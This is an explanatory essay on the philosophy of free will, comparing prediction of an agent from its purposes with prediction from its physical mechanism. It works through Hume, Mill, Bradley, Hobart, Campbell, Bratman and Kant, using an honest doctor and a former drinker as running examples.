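# Predicting an agent from its purpose rather than its mechanism: the compatibilist case and its limits

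## What is the difference between predicting an agent from its purpose and from its mechanism?

To predict an agent from its purpose is to forecast what it will do from what it believes and what it wants, values or has resolved to do. To predict it from its mechanism is to forecast the same behaviour from its physical or computational state and the laws or program that govern it. People routinely predict one another from purpose, mostly without noticing, but nobody can yet predict a whole human being from mechanism.

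Philosophers care how these two kinds of prediction relate because of an old worry that if the laws of physics fix everything a person does, nobody really chooses anything. Yet friends who know each other's values predict each other with some success, and hardly anyone feels less free because of it. Many philosophers have concluded that this kind of predictability is compatible with freedom. Some also argue that a purely physical forecast would miss something about the person, and others reject both claims.

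### One refusal, two forecasts

A hospital administrator asks a doctor with a long reputation for honesty to alter a patient's record so that a late diagnosis looks prompt. A colleague who has worked beside the doctor for ten years predicts that she will refuse. An imagined brain scientist makes the same prediction, using a complete scan of her nervous system and a computer powerful enough to work out what it will do next. She refuses, as both predicted.

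The colleague works from a short list. He must know that the doctor cares about keeping records true, that she understands what the administrator wants, and that nothing else she cares about pulls harder the other way. He has never measured any of this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described how ordinary predictors fill in such a list. They credit the person with the beliefs that bear on her interests and that her experience has put within her reach, and with the desires that someone in her position ought to have. Then they work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. (Dennett called this the intentional stance, and set it beside a physical stance and a design stance.)

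The scientist needs to know the state of every relevant cell in the doctor's body, the laws those cells obey, and everything that will reach her before she answers, including the administrator's exact words, a phone ringing down the corridor, and the coffee she is about to drink. A brain scan alone would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors because a bright star catches her eye. The starlight came from far outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she did. Since no influence travels faster than light, a forecast one minute ahead would in principle need a description of everything within one light-minute of the doctor, about 18 million kilometres in every direction. The result would describe only movements of her lips and hands, which someone would still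 have to recognise as a refusal.

Both forecasts can go wrong. The colleague may have misjudged the doctor's values, perhaps because she has never faced a serious temptation. He may be right about her values but wrong about her beliefs. If the administrator has persuaded her that the original entry was a clerical error, she will change it because she thinks she is correcting a mistake. Or she may be too tired to read what she is signing. Dennett counted irrationality, forgetting, fatigue and malfunction among the conditions that defeat the method, and he conceded that it is poor at detail. It cannot predict a stock trader's exact orders, though it may support a confident bet that the trader will not buy utilities today. Similarly, the colleague can forecast the doctor's refusal but not its wording. The scientist could forecast the exact wording, provided that the measurements are fine enough,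 the laws are the right ones, nothing unmeasured interferes from outside, and the physics contains no real chance.

The two forecasts also hold up under different changes of circumstance. Suppose the administrator asks by email instead of in person, or on Thursday instead of Tuesday. The colleague still predicts a refusal, for the same reason as before. The scientist must recalculate, because each change puts the doctor's brain into a state that the original calculation did not cover. The new calculation may well predict another refusal, but the old one did not guarantee this. Now suppose that a small stroke overnight has damaged the doctor's judgement, or that she has quietly stopped caring about records since a lawsuit last spring. The colleague predicts wrongly because he does not know about the change, while the scientist predicts correctly from a new scan.

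The colleague may know the doctor's character, meaning her lasting tendencies to act and their relative strengths. She tends strongly to tell the truth and perhaps less strongly to please her superiors, and the forecast depends on which tendency is stronger. Or he may know of a governing purpose, a standing aim or commitment that settles many of an agent's particular choices. If she resolved in medical school never to sign a record she believes false, she settled her answer to the administrator years before he asked. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives an everyday example from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which a person commits herself to working hard after dinner, gives that commitment priority, and fits her other plans around it over long stretches of her life.

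A person's character may not match their governing purpose. A timid doctor who likes to please may keep a strict resolution about records, so a colleague who knew only her temperament would wrongly predict that she would give in. A naturally candid doctor may never have made such a resolution.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Philosophers usually take "fix" to mean that a complete description of the world at one time and a complete statement of the laws together logically entail a complete description of the world at any other time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives this as the standard definition. It also gives a stronger one, following David Lewis, which says that any two possible worlds that share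 our laws and match exactly at one moment match at every moment.

Determinism is different from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. A doctor fated to refuse would do so even if she had decided to comply. In a deterministic world, she refuses because she decides to, and her decision is part of the chain of events leading from the distant past to the refusal. Determinism also differs from the thesis that every event has a cause, since a cause may make its effect only probable. And it differs from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, since a non-physical mind could in principle obey deterministic laws.

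Compatibilism is the view that free will or moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this, and *Compatibilism* (2004), the main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the topic, gives two reasons for their worry. If the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, it seems the doctor could not have done anything but refuse. And if conditions sufficient for her refusal existed before she was born, she does not seem to be its ultimate source.

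In this debate, a libertarian believes that people have free will and that free will requires determinism to be false. The word has no political meaning here. A hard determinist agrees that free will and determinism are incompatible, but accepts determinism and so denies free will. Compatibilists hold that determinism would not by itself rule out free will. They need not believe that determinism is true, and some have no opinion on it.

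Free will and moral responsibility are separate questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism stresses. Someone could think the doctor refuses freely and still doubt, on ethical grounds, that anybody is ever morally responsible.

### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is a claim about the world, while predictability depends on what a predictor can know and calculate. This difference is hard to see in Pierre-Simon Laplace's early nineteenth-century example of an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and could analyse all these data. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. But no predictor inside the world could have that much computing power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism concludes that, for finite predictors, predictability and determinism are "simply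 not logically connected at all".

Laplace thought astronomy was a faint human approximation to his imagined intelligence. Astronomy has since supplied a good example of a deterministic system that nobody can predict far ahead. The equations of planetary motion are deterministic: from exact starting positions, velocities and masses they yield one future. The motion is also chaotic, which means that small errors in the starting values grow exponentially. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) puts the time constant of that growth at about 5 million years for the inner planets. An initial error δ₀ therefore becomes, after a time t,

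δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(t / 5 million years).

After 163 million years, an error of one millimetre has grown by a factor of roughly 150 trillion, to the distance between the Earth and the Sun. By the same formula, measuring the starting position a thousand times more finely would delay an error of that size by only about 35 million years. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, put the limit of accurate prediction at a few tens of millions of years. This argument does not require any chance in the motion of the planets.

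Radioactive decay is the opposite case: prediction is reliable whether or not determinism is true. Nobody can predict when a particular uranium nucleus will decay, according to KEK's *Half-Life*, a teaching page from the Japanese particle-physics laboratory, yet physicists can accurately predict how a large lump will decay. Half of the remaining nuclei decay in each half-life. Nave's *Radioactive Half-Life* explains that this regularity follows if individual decays are purely random. The prediction is reliable because there are so many atoms. A gram of uranium contains about 2.5 × 10²¹, and if each has an independent one-in-two chance of decaying within a half-life, the fraction that decays will typically differ from one half by about one part in a hundred billion.

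The KEK page treats the randomness of decay as settled. Philosophers of physics are less sure, because some versions of quantum theory, named after the physicist David Bohm, are deterministic. The forecast for the lump is equally good whether individual decays are determined or pure chance.

The same goes for the doctor. Her brain might be a deterministic system as sensitive as the planets, so that the scientist's calculation goes wrong within seconds while the colleague's forecast comes true. Or her brain might contain real chance at the level of single cells, and she might still turn down every such request for forty years. We therefore can't infer whether determinism is true from the colleague's success or the scientist's failure.

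### Four claims about prediction from purpose

Arguments about prediction from purpose often run together four claims that need separate support:

1. Predictions from purpose succeed, often enough to be worth relying on.
2. They capture something that a physical prediction leaves out.
3. They rest on something other than causes.
4. An agent who is predictable in this way is free, or is responsible for what it does.

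The colleague predicts well, but he may only be using a shortcut. An engineer who understands a thermostat does not need to say that it wants the room warmer, and perhaps a good enough scientist would not need to mention the doctor's honesty. Dennett considered the possibility, as an objection to his own view, that people talk of beliefs and desires only because they cannot do the physics. If so, the colleague's forecast is useful, but it contains no fact about the doctor that the scientist lacks.

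If the physical forecast does leave something out, what it omits may still be an ordinary cause. A brass key and a steel key with the same cut open the same lock. A complete list of the atoms in one of them would not identify the cut as what matters, yet the cut works by pushing pins. The doctor's honesty might likewise be a pattern that many different brain states could realise and an ordinary cause of her refusal. Whether reasons are causes at all is a separate, long-running dispute.

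Someone might hold that reasons explain actions without causing them and still conclude that nobody is free, for instance because nobody chooses the reasons they act on. But many believers in free will, typically including compatibilists, accept that free actions have causes. Libertarians disagree among themselves about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains that Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann hold that a free action need have no cause, while Robert Kane locates freedom in decisions that earlier events cause without making them inevitable. On a view like Kane's, a person weighing two options may decide freely while there is still a real chance, up to the last moment, that she decides the other way, so she could be free even if her friends predict her badly.

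Successfully predicting what an agent will do from her purposes does not by itself show that she is responsible for doing it. A friend can predict, from the craving alone, that an addict will take the drug on offer. That forecast rests on what the addict wants, just as the colleague's rests on what the doctor values, but few people would take it as proof of freedom. Or suppose somebody had secretly made the doctor honest by tampering with her brain. The colleague, unaware of this, would predict her behavior just as well as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement describes how philosophers disagree about such cases. Derk Pereboom argues that an agent is not responsible for conduct that results from this kind of manipulation. Harry Frankfurt replied that a manipulator can give someone a new character and leave her fully responsible for what she then does. They could agree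 on every forecast the colleague makes and still disagree about whether the doctor is responsible.

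## Why have philosophers thought that being predictable from character leaves a person free?

People constantly rely on each other to act in character, and they don't think anyone is less free because of it. David Hume and some later philosophers concluded that freedom does not require unpredictability. Their libertarian opponents accept that people are largely predictable but disagree about what this implies for freedom.

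### Relying on people as on walls

Hume made the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and again in section VIII of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He began with what we mean when we call a physical event necessary. When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer never sees anything that forces the second ball to move. She has always seen movement follow such a blow, so she expects it. Hume held that our idea of necessity contains only the constant conjunction between kinds of event and the mind's habit of inferring one from the other.

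He then looked for the same two things in human conduct. Motives such as ambition, greed and friendship go with the same sorts of action in every age and country. People treat exceptions to this as they treat exceptions in nature. When an obliging man gives a peevish answer, they suppose he has a toothache or has missed his dinner. People also draw inferences from the regularity. For example, a craftsman who takes his goods to market at a fair price expects to find buyers.

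Hume's best-known example is a prisoner with neither money nor influence. The gaoler's obstinacy convinces him that he cannot escape as much as the walls do, and he would rather try to break the stone and iron than change the gaoler's mind. On the way to the scaffold, he is as certain that his guards will stay loyal as that the axe will kill him. He expects the soldiers to refuse to let him go, the executioner to act and his head to come off, and he notices no difference when he passes from a human link in this chain to a physical one. Hume concluded that human actions are necessary in the same sense as physical events, and that everyone who hires, trusts or threatens another person already acts on this belief.

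Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not to act as one's will determines. The gaoler has this power, because he could open the door if he chose to. He still has it even though the prisoner is certain that he won't choose to. Hume added that blame depends on the link between character and action, because an action is over in a moment and gives nobody a reason to blame the person afterwards unless it came from something lasting in him.

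Much depends here on Hume's thin account of necessity. Someone who thinks that physical causes compel their effects can reply that Hume showed only that we are equally confident about the gaoler and the wall. In his public lectures *The Problem of Freedom*, the Harvard philosopher Palmer (1911) quoted the prisoner passage and objected that the two expectations feel different even when they are equally strong, because we rarely forget altogether that a person might choose otherwise. That may be so, but the prisoner can also imagine the wall falling down. Hume had already compared the two possibilities, noting that a trusted guest may go mad and stab his host, just as an earthquake may bring down a solid house.

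### Which predictions do people resent?

John Stuart Mill restated the argument in book VI of *A System of Logic* (1843). He held that if we knew a person thoroughly, and knew every inducement acting on him, we could predict his conduct as certainly as any physical event. He thought we hesitate in practice only because we doubt that we know enough. He denied that such knowledge conflicts with our feeling of freedom. People don't feel less free because their close friends are sure how they will act, and they may take their friends' doubt as an insult. Mill also noted that religious defenders of free will had always held it consistent with God's foreknowledge, and he concluded that it must be consistent with anyone else's.

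Mill also wanted to keep his readers from becoming fatalists. Followers of the reformer Robert Owen taught that a person cannot change his character because circumstances form it for him. Mill answered that the person's own wish to change is one of those circumstances. The Jesuit Maher, in his textbook *Psychology*, found this inconsistent because, if determinism is true, the wish to improve is given to a person just as the shape of his nose is. Mill accepted that the wish has outside causes, but argued that someone who has it can often succeed. This answers a person who thinks effort is useless, but not Maher, who wanted to know how anyone could be responsible for having the wish or lacking it.

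Palmer was a libertarian about free will, but he agreed with Mill that being thought unpredictable can be insulting. He recalled pausing over a chess move as a young man and wondering whether an expert watching him could predict it. If he had been a beginner, the expert would have had no idea what he might do, and might even have had to allow for illegal moves. If he had been an accomplished player, the expert might have whispered that he had only one move, an attack with the black bishop. Palmer realised that he would have found this prediction flattering. He thought the same was true in moral life, where a man will not feel complimented if a friend says that, as a free person, he might tell the truth or might lie.

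Palmer added a case without praise, since people might enjoy such forecasts only for the praise in them. A friend who has lived with him correctly predicts that he will put his left arm into his coat first. Palmer said he would smile at being known so well.

In *Ethical Studies* (1876), Bradley asked which predictions people do object to, and what responsibility means to "the plain man", someone with no theory of the matter. The plain man thinks he must answer for an act if he is the same person who did it, willed it without compulsion, knew what he was doing, and could tell right from wrong. Bradley then imagined a believer in undetermined free will telling him that, before he acts, it is never certain how he will act. The man replies that it depends what sort of man he is. He is indignant at the suggestion that he might commit the foulest crimes whenever the chance arose, and he may hit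 someone who says this of his friend.

The plain man does not mind a forecast that he will protect his employer's interests and not rob him. Bradley called this "simple prediction founded on knowledge of character". But suppose that at forty he is shown a calculation, made before his birth, that derives every event of his life from his natural endowment and the circumstances that would bear on him. Bradley believed the man would be seriously perplexed and "in a manner outraged", though he would not go so far as to say that the man would begin to doubt his own responsibility.

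Bradley's use of "rational prediction" can mislead a modern reader, because he meant the kind of prediction that people resent, while some authors use the term for prediction from purpose, the kind a friend makes. In the pre-birth calculation, the events of the man's life are "rationally deduced", meaning derived by reasoning from elements that existed before he did. That phrase appears in a shortened reprint of the essay, Bradley (1911), in *Anglo-American Philosophies of Penal Law*, but the label "rational prediction" comes from the contents list of the full book.

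The friend starts from a character that already exists, whereas the calculator derives the character itself. In the full essay, the plain man complains that he cannot see what has become of his self if another person can work out how he came to be, like a sum in arithmetic. Ordinary people also believe, as Bradley put it, that a gulf divides them from the material world, so they think a mechanical account of their will describes something else. Bradley thought ordinary beliefs about responsibility clashed both with the doctrine of undetermined free will and with the doctrine of necessity, once necessity means more than the regularity of a person's choices.

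Bradley's contrast is close to the one between purpose and mechanism, but not the same. The imagined scientist scans the honest doctor as she is today, including whatever in her brain makes her honest, whereas Bradley's calculator begins before the person it predicts exists. His example also changes several things at once: the forecast is made much earlier, covers a whole life, and starts from different materials. The plain man might be objecting to any of these changes.

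Palmer described a lecturer who tells his class that the absent Mr Smith will arrive at four minutes past nine, walk past the desk waving his hand, go a dozen steps further and then turn back to a seat by the door. Mr Smith does exactly this. When he learns that the lecturer foretold every movement, he feels like a clockwork toy to which someone else holds the key. The lecturer then explains that he knew Mr Smith wanted to be there and that his train was due just after nine. He also knew that Mr Smith disliked stale air and, because his sight was poor, had to go close to the window to see whether it was open. The wave was Mr Smith's usual apology for passing the desk. Palmer thought this explanation would remove Mr Smith's annoyance, although the forecast was the same. He concluded that people mind a prediction when they suspect that it rests on something external to themselves.

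Some of the annoyance may have nothing to do with freedom. Palmer admitted that the remark about the coat would be offensive from a stranger, which sounds more like a complaint about privacy. He and Bradley also relied on their own sense of how people would react, without asking anybody.

A compatibilist can accept the outrage but deny that it shows a threat to freedom. If determinism is true, the friend and the calculator are both right about the man, and the calculator can also explain how he came to have the character that the friend relies on. Modern arguments about agents whom someone designed in advance concern whether the origin of a person's character affects his responsibility.

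### Could an act be a person's own without coming from her character?

Mill thought that being predictable does not make a person less free. R. E. Hobart (the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller) went further. In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934), he argued that a person wills freely only so far as something about her determines what she wills. He did not claim that determinism is true, and he allowed that human choice might include small undetermined swerves, but he thought any such swerve would reduce a person's freedom.

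He defined character as "the sum of a man's tendencies to action, considered in their relative strength". His argument starts from how people judge themselves. Someone who thinks "How selfish of me!" is attributing a bad quality to herself at the time of the act, and regretting having it. Similarly, "Well done" credits the doer with being a person capable of such a thing, and we withhold the credit if the good result was an accident. Moral judgement of this kind therefore assumes that the act came from what the person was like.

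Hobart argues against the indeterminist, who says that a free act comes from the self but that the person's character, wishes and habits do not settle it. When the indeterminist calls the self good because of the act, he gives it a character. Either the self has a character that produced the act, or the act came from nothing and we can learn nothing about anyone from it. Suppose that nothing about the doctor, including her honesty and her fear of the administrator, settled whether she would refuse, and the refusal simply occurred. Hobart compared such a volition to one that "a freakish demon" had thrown into someone's mind. The colleague could not have predicted the refusal, and the doctor could take no credit for it.

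Hobart argued that the doctor could nevertheless have complied. Saying that someone can lift a lamp means that it will rise if she grasps it and pushes upwards. In the same way, saying that the doctor could have chosen to comply means that she would have chosen it if she had wanted to. This can be true even though her colleague knew that she would not want to. One might object that her actual wish could have led only to a refusal. Hobart replied that "could" describes the person and her powers, and a passing wish has no such powers.

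The Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell thought that answers of this type miss the point. In *Has the Self “Free Will”?* (1957), he observed that people begin to doubt moral responsibility when they meet theories on which every choice is necessary. Telling them that the doctor would have acted differently if she had chosen differently does not help, because that is consistent with those theories. They want to know whether she could have chosen differently with her wishes and circumstances exactly as they were.

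Hobart's argument has a gap, because an act can come from a character that did not make it certain. Suppose the doctor's honesty makes her 95 per cent likely to refuse, and she does. Her honesty still seems to explain the refusal, and the colleague was right to expect it. Hobart would reply that the act is hers only to the extent that she determined it, but it is hard to see why a five per cent chance of giving in should make the refusal any less hers. Robert Kane's kind of libertarianism depends on such cases being possible.

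Maher and Palmer both attacked the slogan that the strongest motive always wins, because it is empty if the only test of a motive's strength is whether it won. Hobart's definition of character, which relies on "relative strength", could become empty in the same way. If we judged the strength of the doctor's honesty from the refusal we are trying to explain, the refusal would automatically fit her character. The colleague avoids this by judging the strength of her honesty from ten years of earlier conduct.

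Campbell denied that an act independent of character must come from nowhere. A person struggling against temptation knows that the effort is her own and that it goes against her character's inclinations. He inferred that the self's nature includes both the character it has formed so far and a power to reshape that character. An outside observer cannot see this power, and Campbell thought determinists called it meaningless because they refused to consult their own experience of deciding.

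Hobart had already compared belief in a self behind the character to a story about German villagers who listened to their pastor explain a locomotive part by part, nodded, and then asked whether there was a horse inside. If such a self makes the decision, we can ask why it decided as it did. Hobart saw only two possible answers, that it preferred to or that there was no reason. Campbell rejected the demand for a reason because, he said, asking what accounts for a free act assumes that determinism is true. His objection is fair, but it leaves him without an explanation of why one person makes the effort and another does not.

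### How libertarians explain successful prediction

Maher defined free will as a rational agent's ability either to will or to hold back when everything needed for willing is already in place. He granted that people act without deliberating much of the time, and that the weight of their motives influences them even when they do deliberate. He therefore accepted that a being who knew all the forces acting on a man could predict what he would do "with the greatest probability", and denied only that it could do so with certainty.

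Maher considered the objection that social life depends on forecasting what others will do. He replied that most such forecasts concern acts that nobody deliberates about. When people do deliberate and no serious moral question arises, they freely follow their spontaneous inclination, which their character and motives produce. Even where morality is plainly at stake, he thought, only people aiming at a virtuous life often resist pleasure. In his view, other people's actions seem so determined because we know something of their motives and characters but cannot observe their wills, and when our predictions succeed, we easily forget about the will. Yet we still blame people for deliberate wrongdoing, which Maher took as proof that we do not believe they had to do it. Hobart would have rejected this inference, since he thought that blame presupposes determination.

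If people are free to go against their inclinations but usually follow them, a friend will usually predict their actions correctly. This explains Hume's observations just as well as determinism does. It also means that only a perfect record of predictions could count against Maher's view.

Maher also answered Mill's appeal to God's foreknowledge. In his view, God sees all times at once rather than inferring what people will do from their characters. Seeing an act doesn't force it to happen, just as our certainty about what someone did yesterday didn't force her to do it. For anyone who believes this, Mill's step from divine to human foreknowledge fails, because a human forecaster has to infer what people will do.

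Determinists of the period also pointed to statistics. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle argued that the general condition of society produces suicides, because their number is so regular. Maher replied that a total can stay steady while individuals vary freely. Palmer replied that a table records acts without causing them, and joked that otherwise a man might have to give up marrying because the year's list was full. They were right about the logic, as the lump of decaying uranium shows.

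Palmer added an account of how people become predictable. Someone in a new situation considers several options and freely chooses one. When the situation recurs, he doesn't need to consider them all again, and after a few repetitions he acts without thinking. Palmer, for example, did not decide every morning whether to wear clothes. He called all of a person's habits of this kind character. A sensible person builds it deliberately, because it leaves him free to think about larger matters. On this account, people become more predictable as they mature because they have already freely made so many of their choices.

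If Palmer is right, a libertarian can accept Mill's remark about friends and still hold that free will is real. But Palmer's account places the freedom in past choices, and the determinist can ask whether the first choice, made before there was a habit, was free. Palmer's own example raises this problem, because his parents decided that he would wear clothes and he confirmed their choice once he could dress himself. Many habits must begin with somebody else's decision.

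Palmer also argued that if knowledge of causes makes prediction certain, a man should predict himself better than his neighbours can, yet he often feels less sure than they do. An upright man's neighbours take it for granted that he will never steal, while he has doubts. When Jesus said at the Last Supper that one of the disciples would betray him, each of them wondered whether he was the one. Palmer suggested that each of us knows of alternatives in our own case that we cannot see in anyone else's. A determinist can reply that the upright man doubts himself because he knows about temptations he has never mentioned to his neighbours. Similarly, a driver who hears a faint knocking in the engine is less sure of arriving than her passengers are, but her doubt is not evidence that the engine has free will.

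### Does Campbell's reply leave everyday prediction intact?

Campbell thought that a person exercises free will only when her strongest desire conflicts with what she thinks she ought to do, and she decides whether to make the effort to do her duty. He drew this conclusion from how people judge someone with a bad upbringing. They make allowances for him because he has stronger temptations to overcome, but they still hold him fully responsible for how hard he tries.

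Campbell then considered the objection that such a freedom would make friends unpredictable. We expect a dog-lover not to kick the mongrel yapping at his heels, and we would be astonished if a man with a horror of drink suddenly developed a passion for whisky. He replied that most choices involve no conflict between duty and desire, and character settles those. Where there is a conflict, the person will do either what she thinks right or what she most wants, which still rules out wild behaviour. We can often say which is likelier, too. A chronic tippler and a moderate drinker may both believe that they should refuse another glass, but refusing takes the tippler far more effort, and greater efforts are rarer, so he is less likely to refuse.

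The colleague can still predict what the doctor will do if the doctor has no wish to falsify the record. Hume's prisoner can still predict what the gaoler will do, because the prisoner has no money and so the gaoler has little to tempt him, except perhaps pity. But then neither the doctor nor the gaoler exercises free will on that day. Campbell accepted this. He said that when we praise someone for an act that her settled character made inevitable, we are really praising the earlier choices that formed her character. A doctor who had never struggled to tell the truth, even as a child, would then seem to deserve no praise for her honesty.

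If the prisoner does have money and the gaoler has debts, Campbell allows only a probable forecast, and he may not be entitled even to that. The strength of a desire is part of a person's character, and Campbell insisted that character cannot help decide whether a person opposes her own character. If a strong craving makes the tippler less likely to try to resist it, then his character is influencing the decision after all.

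Campbell could avoid this by separating the effort that a situation requires from the effort that the person makes. Call the first *g* and the second *E*. Character fixes *g*, the self alone decides *E*, and the person does her duty when *E* is at least as great as *g*. The probability of that,

P(*E* ≥ *g*),

falls as *g* rises, even if nothing in her character affects *E*. The tippler would then fail more often than the moderate drinker although he tries just as hard. This fits Campbell's view that the two deserve equal praise for equal effort.

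But it also implies that two people who face the same gap between duty and desire are equally likely to resist, whatever they have done before, and nobody predicts people that way. Consider a former drinker who has refused a drink every evening for ten years, though his craving is as strong as ever. His friends are confident that he will refuse again tonight. If each refusal were a separate free choice with a 99 per cent chance of success, he would have had about a 2.5 per cent chance of getting through the first year. To have an even chance of lasting ten years, he would have needed a success rate of about 99.98 per cent an evening. The obvious explanation is that something lasting in him keeps producing the effort.

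Campbell might say that the man's steady tendency to make the effort belongs to his nature rather than his character. By Hobart's definition, though, that tendency is part of his character, and the man's friends are predicting from it.

Most everyday prediction is therefore compatible with Campbell's reply. Friends do not usually claim certainty, and how often they are right about character is a question for psychologists. Campbell has more trouble explaining our confidence in people who keep resisting a strong temptation. He has to admit that something stable in the self makes the effort likely, which would concede much of Hobart's case.

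## How can one standing choice make many later actions predictable?

The former drinker's friends expect him to refuse a drink tonight because they think he settled the matter ten years ago. If they are right, his refusals since then have followed from that one choice, not from thousands of separate choices that happen to agree. Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how an earlier decision can govern later actions.

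### What an intention does

Philosophers have often treated an intention as a combination of a desire and a belief. A man who raises his arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), started instead from intentions about the future, such as his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, and gave two reasons for having them. People often lack time to deliberate when they have to act, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate with each other, and his wife can plan to meet him only if he has settled when he is coming.

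Because he intends to fly on Sunday, he must find a way to get to the airport. His plans also have to be consistent with one another and with what he believes, which rules out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to see an old friend then. He could still take a cab or a bus afterwards, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Meanwhile, he does not keep asking himself whether to fly at all. Bratman held that an intention by its nature resists reconsideration unless something relevant changes, and to some extent even then.

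A friend who knows these two plans can therefore predict that Bratman will arrange transport, ignore the limousine, turn down invitations for Sunday night and be at the airport in time. The friend would also have to know how much Bratman minds spending money to predict whether he will take the cab or the bus.

Bratman was most interested in how intentions resist reconsideration. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre rather than to a piano concert. When she arrives, the tickets cost more than she expected, or she learns that a string quartet is also playing that night. If she reconsidered, she might reasonably go elsewhere. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements she has built around the plan. Bratman concluded that it is often reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have dropped on reflection. Usually the woman's habits determine, without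 any deliberation, which surprises make her stop and think. Bratman judged such habits by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run.

On Bratman's account, a predictor can ignore many changes in the facts because the agent will ignore them too. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best, given what the person now believes. If an intention were only that, the predictor would have to work out the answer again whenever the facts changed. Bratman's account does require the predictor to know how easily the agent reopens a question, as well as what she intends. Some news will make any rational person think again. For example, she can't rationally go on intending to catch a flight that she believes the airline has cancelled.

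### Fifty drinks

Suppose people will offer a woman a drink on 50 occasions this year. Suppose also that she decides afresh each time, and that each time she has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. A forecast that she will refuse on any one occasion is a good bet. The probability that she refuses on all of them is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about half of one per cent. Now suppose instead that she has resolved not to drink this year, and that there is a 95 per cent chance that the resolution holds throughout. The probability of 50 refusals is then at least 95 per cent. It may be slightly higher, because she could drop the resolution and still happen to refuse every drink.

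This comparison is a little unfair, since the resolution also makes her more likely to refuse on any given occasion. We can remove that difference by supposing that the resolution has only a 90 per cent chance of holding, and that she accepts every drink if it fails. Each individual refusal is then as likely as it was when she decided afresh, but the probability of 50 refusals is 90 per cent, because they all depend on whether the resolution holds.

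Forecasts that all depend on one resolution are also right or wrong together. A friend who predicts 50 of her refusals should expect five mistakes on average, whether she decides afresh each time or her resolution settles every case. If she decides afresh, the mistakes will be scattered over the year, with only about a 1 per cent chance of more than ten. If the resolution settles every case, he will probably make no mistakes, but there is a one in ten chance that he will be wrong all 50 times.

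The honest doctor's colleague runs the same risk. If she gave up her resolution about records after last spring's lawsuit, he will be wrong about how she responds to every false entry the administrator proposes from then on, and he could not have foreseen this from his ten years of correct predictions. But he should learn a great deal from his first mistake. If someone who had sworn off drink accepts one, her friends have reason to doubt all their forecasts about her drinking, whereas they would have little reason to change their next forecast if she had been deciding afresh each time.

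A sceptic might say that the resolution explains nothing. If it could collapse on any of the 50 occasions, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each one to have a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year. We seem to have replaced one unexplained number with a bigger one. Bratman's point about reconsideration suggests an answer. Suppose that the woman always refuses when she does not reopen the question, and that whenever she does reopen it she has a 90 per cent chance of deciding to refuse. If she reopens it *k* times during the year, the probability of 50 refusals is

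0.9ᵏ.

Her chance of staying sober throughout is half of one per cent if she reconsiders whether to drink every time, 59 per cent if she reconsiders five times, and 90 per cent if she reconsiders once. She can be more predictable than a woman who decides afresh each time without being any better at resisting the case for a drink, because she considers it less often.

### Kant's supreme maxim

In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Immanuel Kant traced all of a person's conduct to a single governing choice. He held that a desire moves a person to act only if she has made it part of a maxim, a rule for her own conduct. Her particular maxims rest on one supreme maxim, her disposition, which "can be one only and applies universally to the whole use of freedom". Everybody cares about both duty and their own happiness, but a good person puts duty first and pursues happiness only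 if duty allows it. An evil person reverses this order, doing her duty only if it suits her happiness. Kant thought that nobody could be good in some matters and evil in others, because someone who puts duty first only some of the time has not made doing so her rule.

Even if we could see which order a person had adopted, we might not be able to predict how she would act when duty and happiness conflict. Kant thought that a person with a good maxim may be too weak to follow it. A person with an evil one may behave well for years, because honesty is usually in her interest. It spares her the trouble of keeping her lies consistent, for example, and Kant also mentioned the liar who reforms for the sake of his reputation.

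Two doctors could therefore have equally spotless records even if one cares about the truth and the other about her good name. A colleague who thought the second doctor loved the truth would predict her correctly until a false entry would protect her name better than a true one. The administrator's request about the late diagnosis might be the first such occasion. Kant added that nobody can observe a disposition with certainty, even their own. So although the supreme maxim determines a person's moral character, it is little help in predicting what they will do.

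Kant wrote in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and all the outside circumstances that could influence them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and still maintain that he is free. This calculation starts from the man's psychology rather than his cells, but it resembles the imagined scientist's forecast more than a friend's because it requires a complete list of motives and circumstances.

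A few pages before this passage, which sounds like Hume or Mill when read alone, Kant had attacked as "a wretched subterfuge" the view that an action is free if its causes lie inside the agent, among his own ideas and desires. In that sense, he wrote, a projectile in flight moves freely, and so does a clock, since nobody has to push its hands. He argued that if my action follows necessarily from past events, which are no longer in my power, it isn't made free by the fact that some of those events were my own thoughts. I would have the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up.

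Kant thus agreed with incompatibilists that a being that exists only in time would not be free, but he denied that people exist only in time. He argued that causal laws govern things as they appear to us. The same man, considered as a thing in himself, is outside time and freely gives himself the character that determines the whole course of his life. The motives that would let us calculate his conduct are therefore products of his freedom. Kant used this to explain why we blame people who seem to have been born wicked and incapable of improvement. He thought their steady wickedness resulted from principles they had freely adopted.

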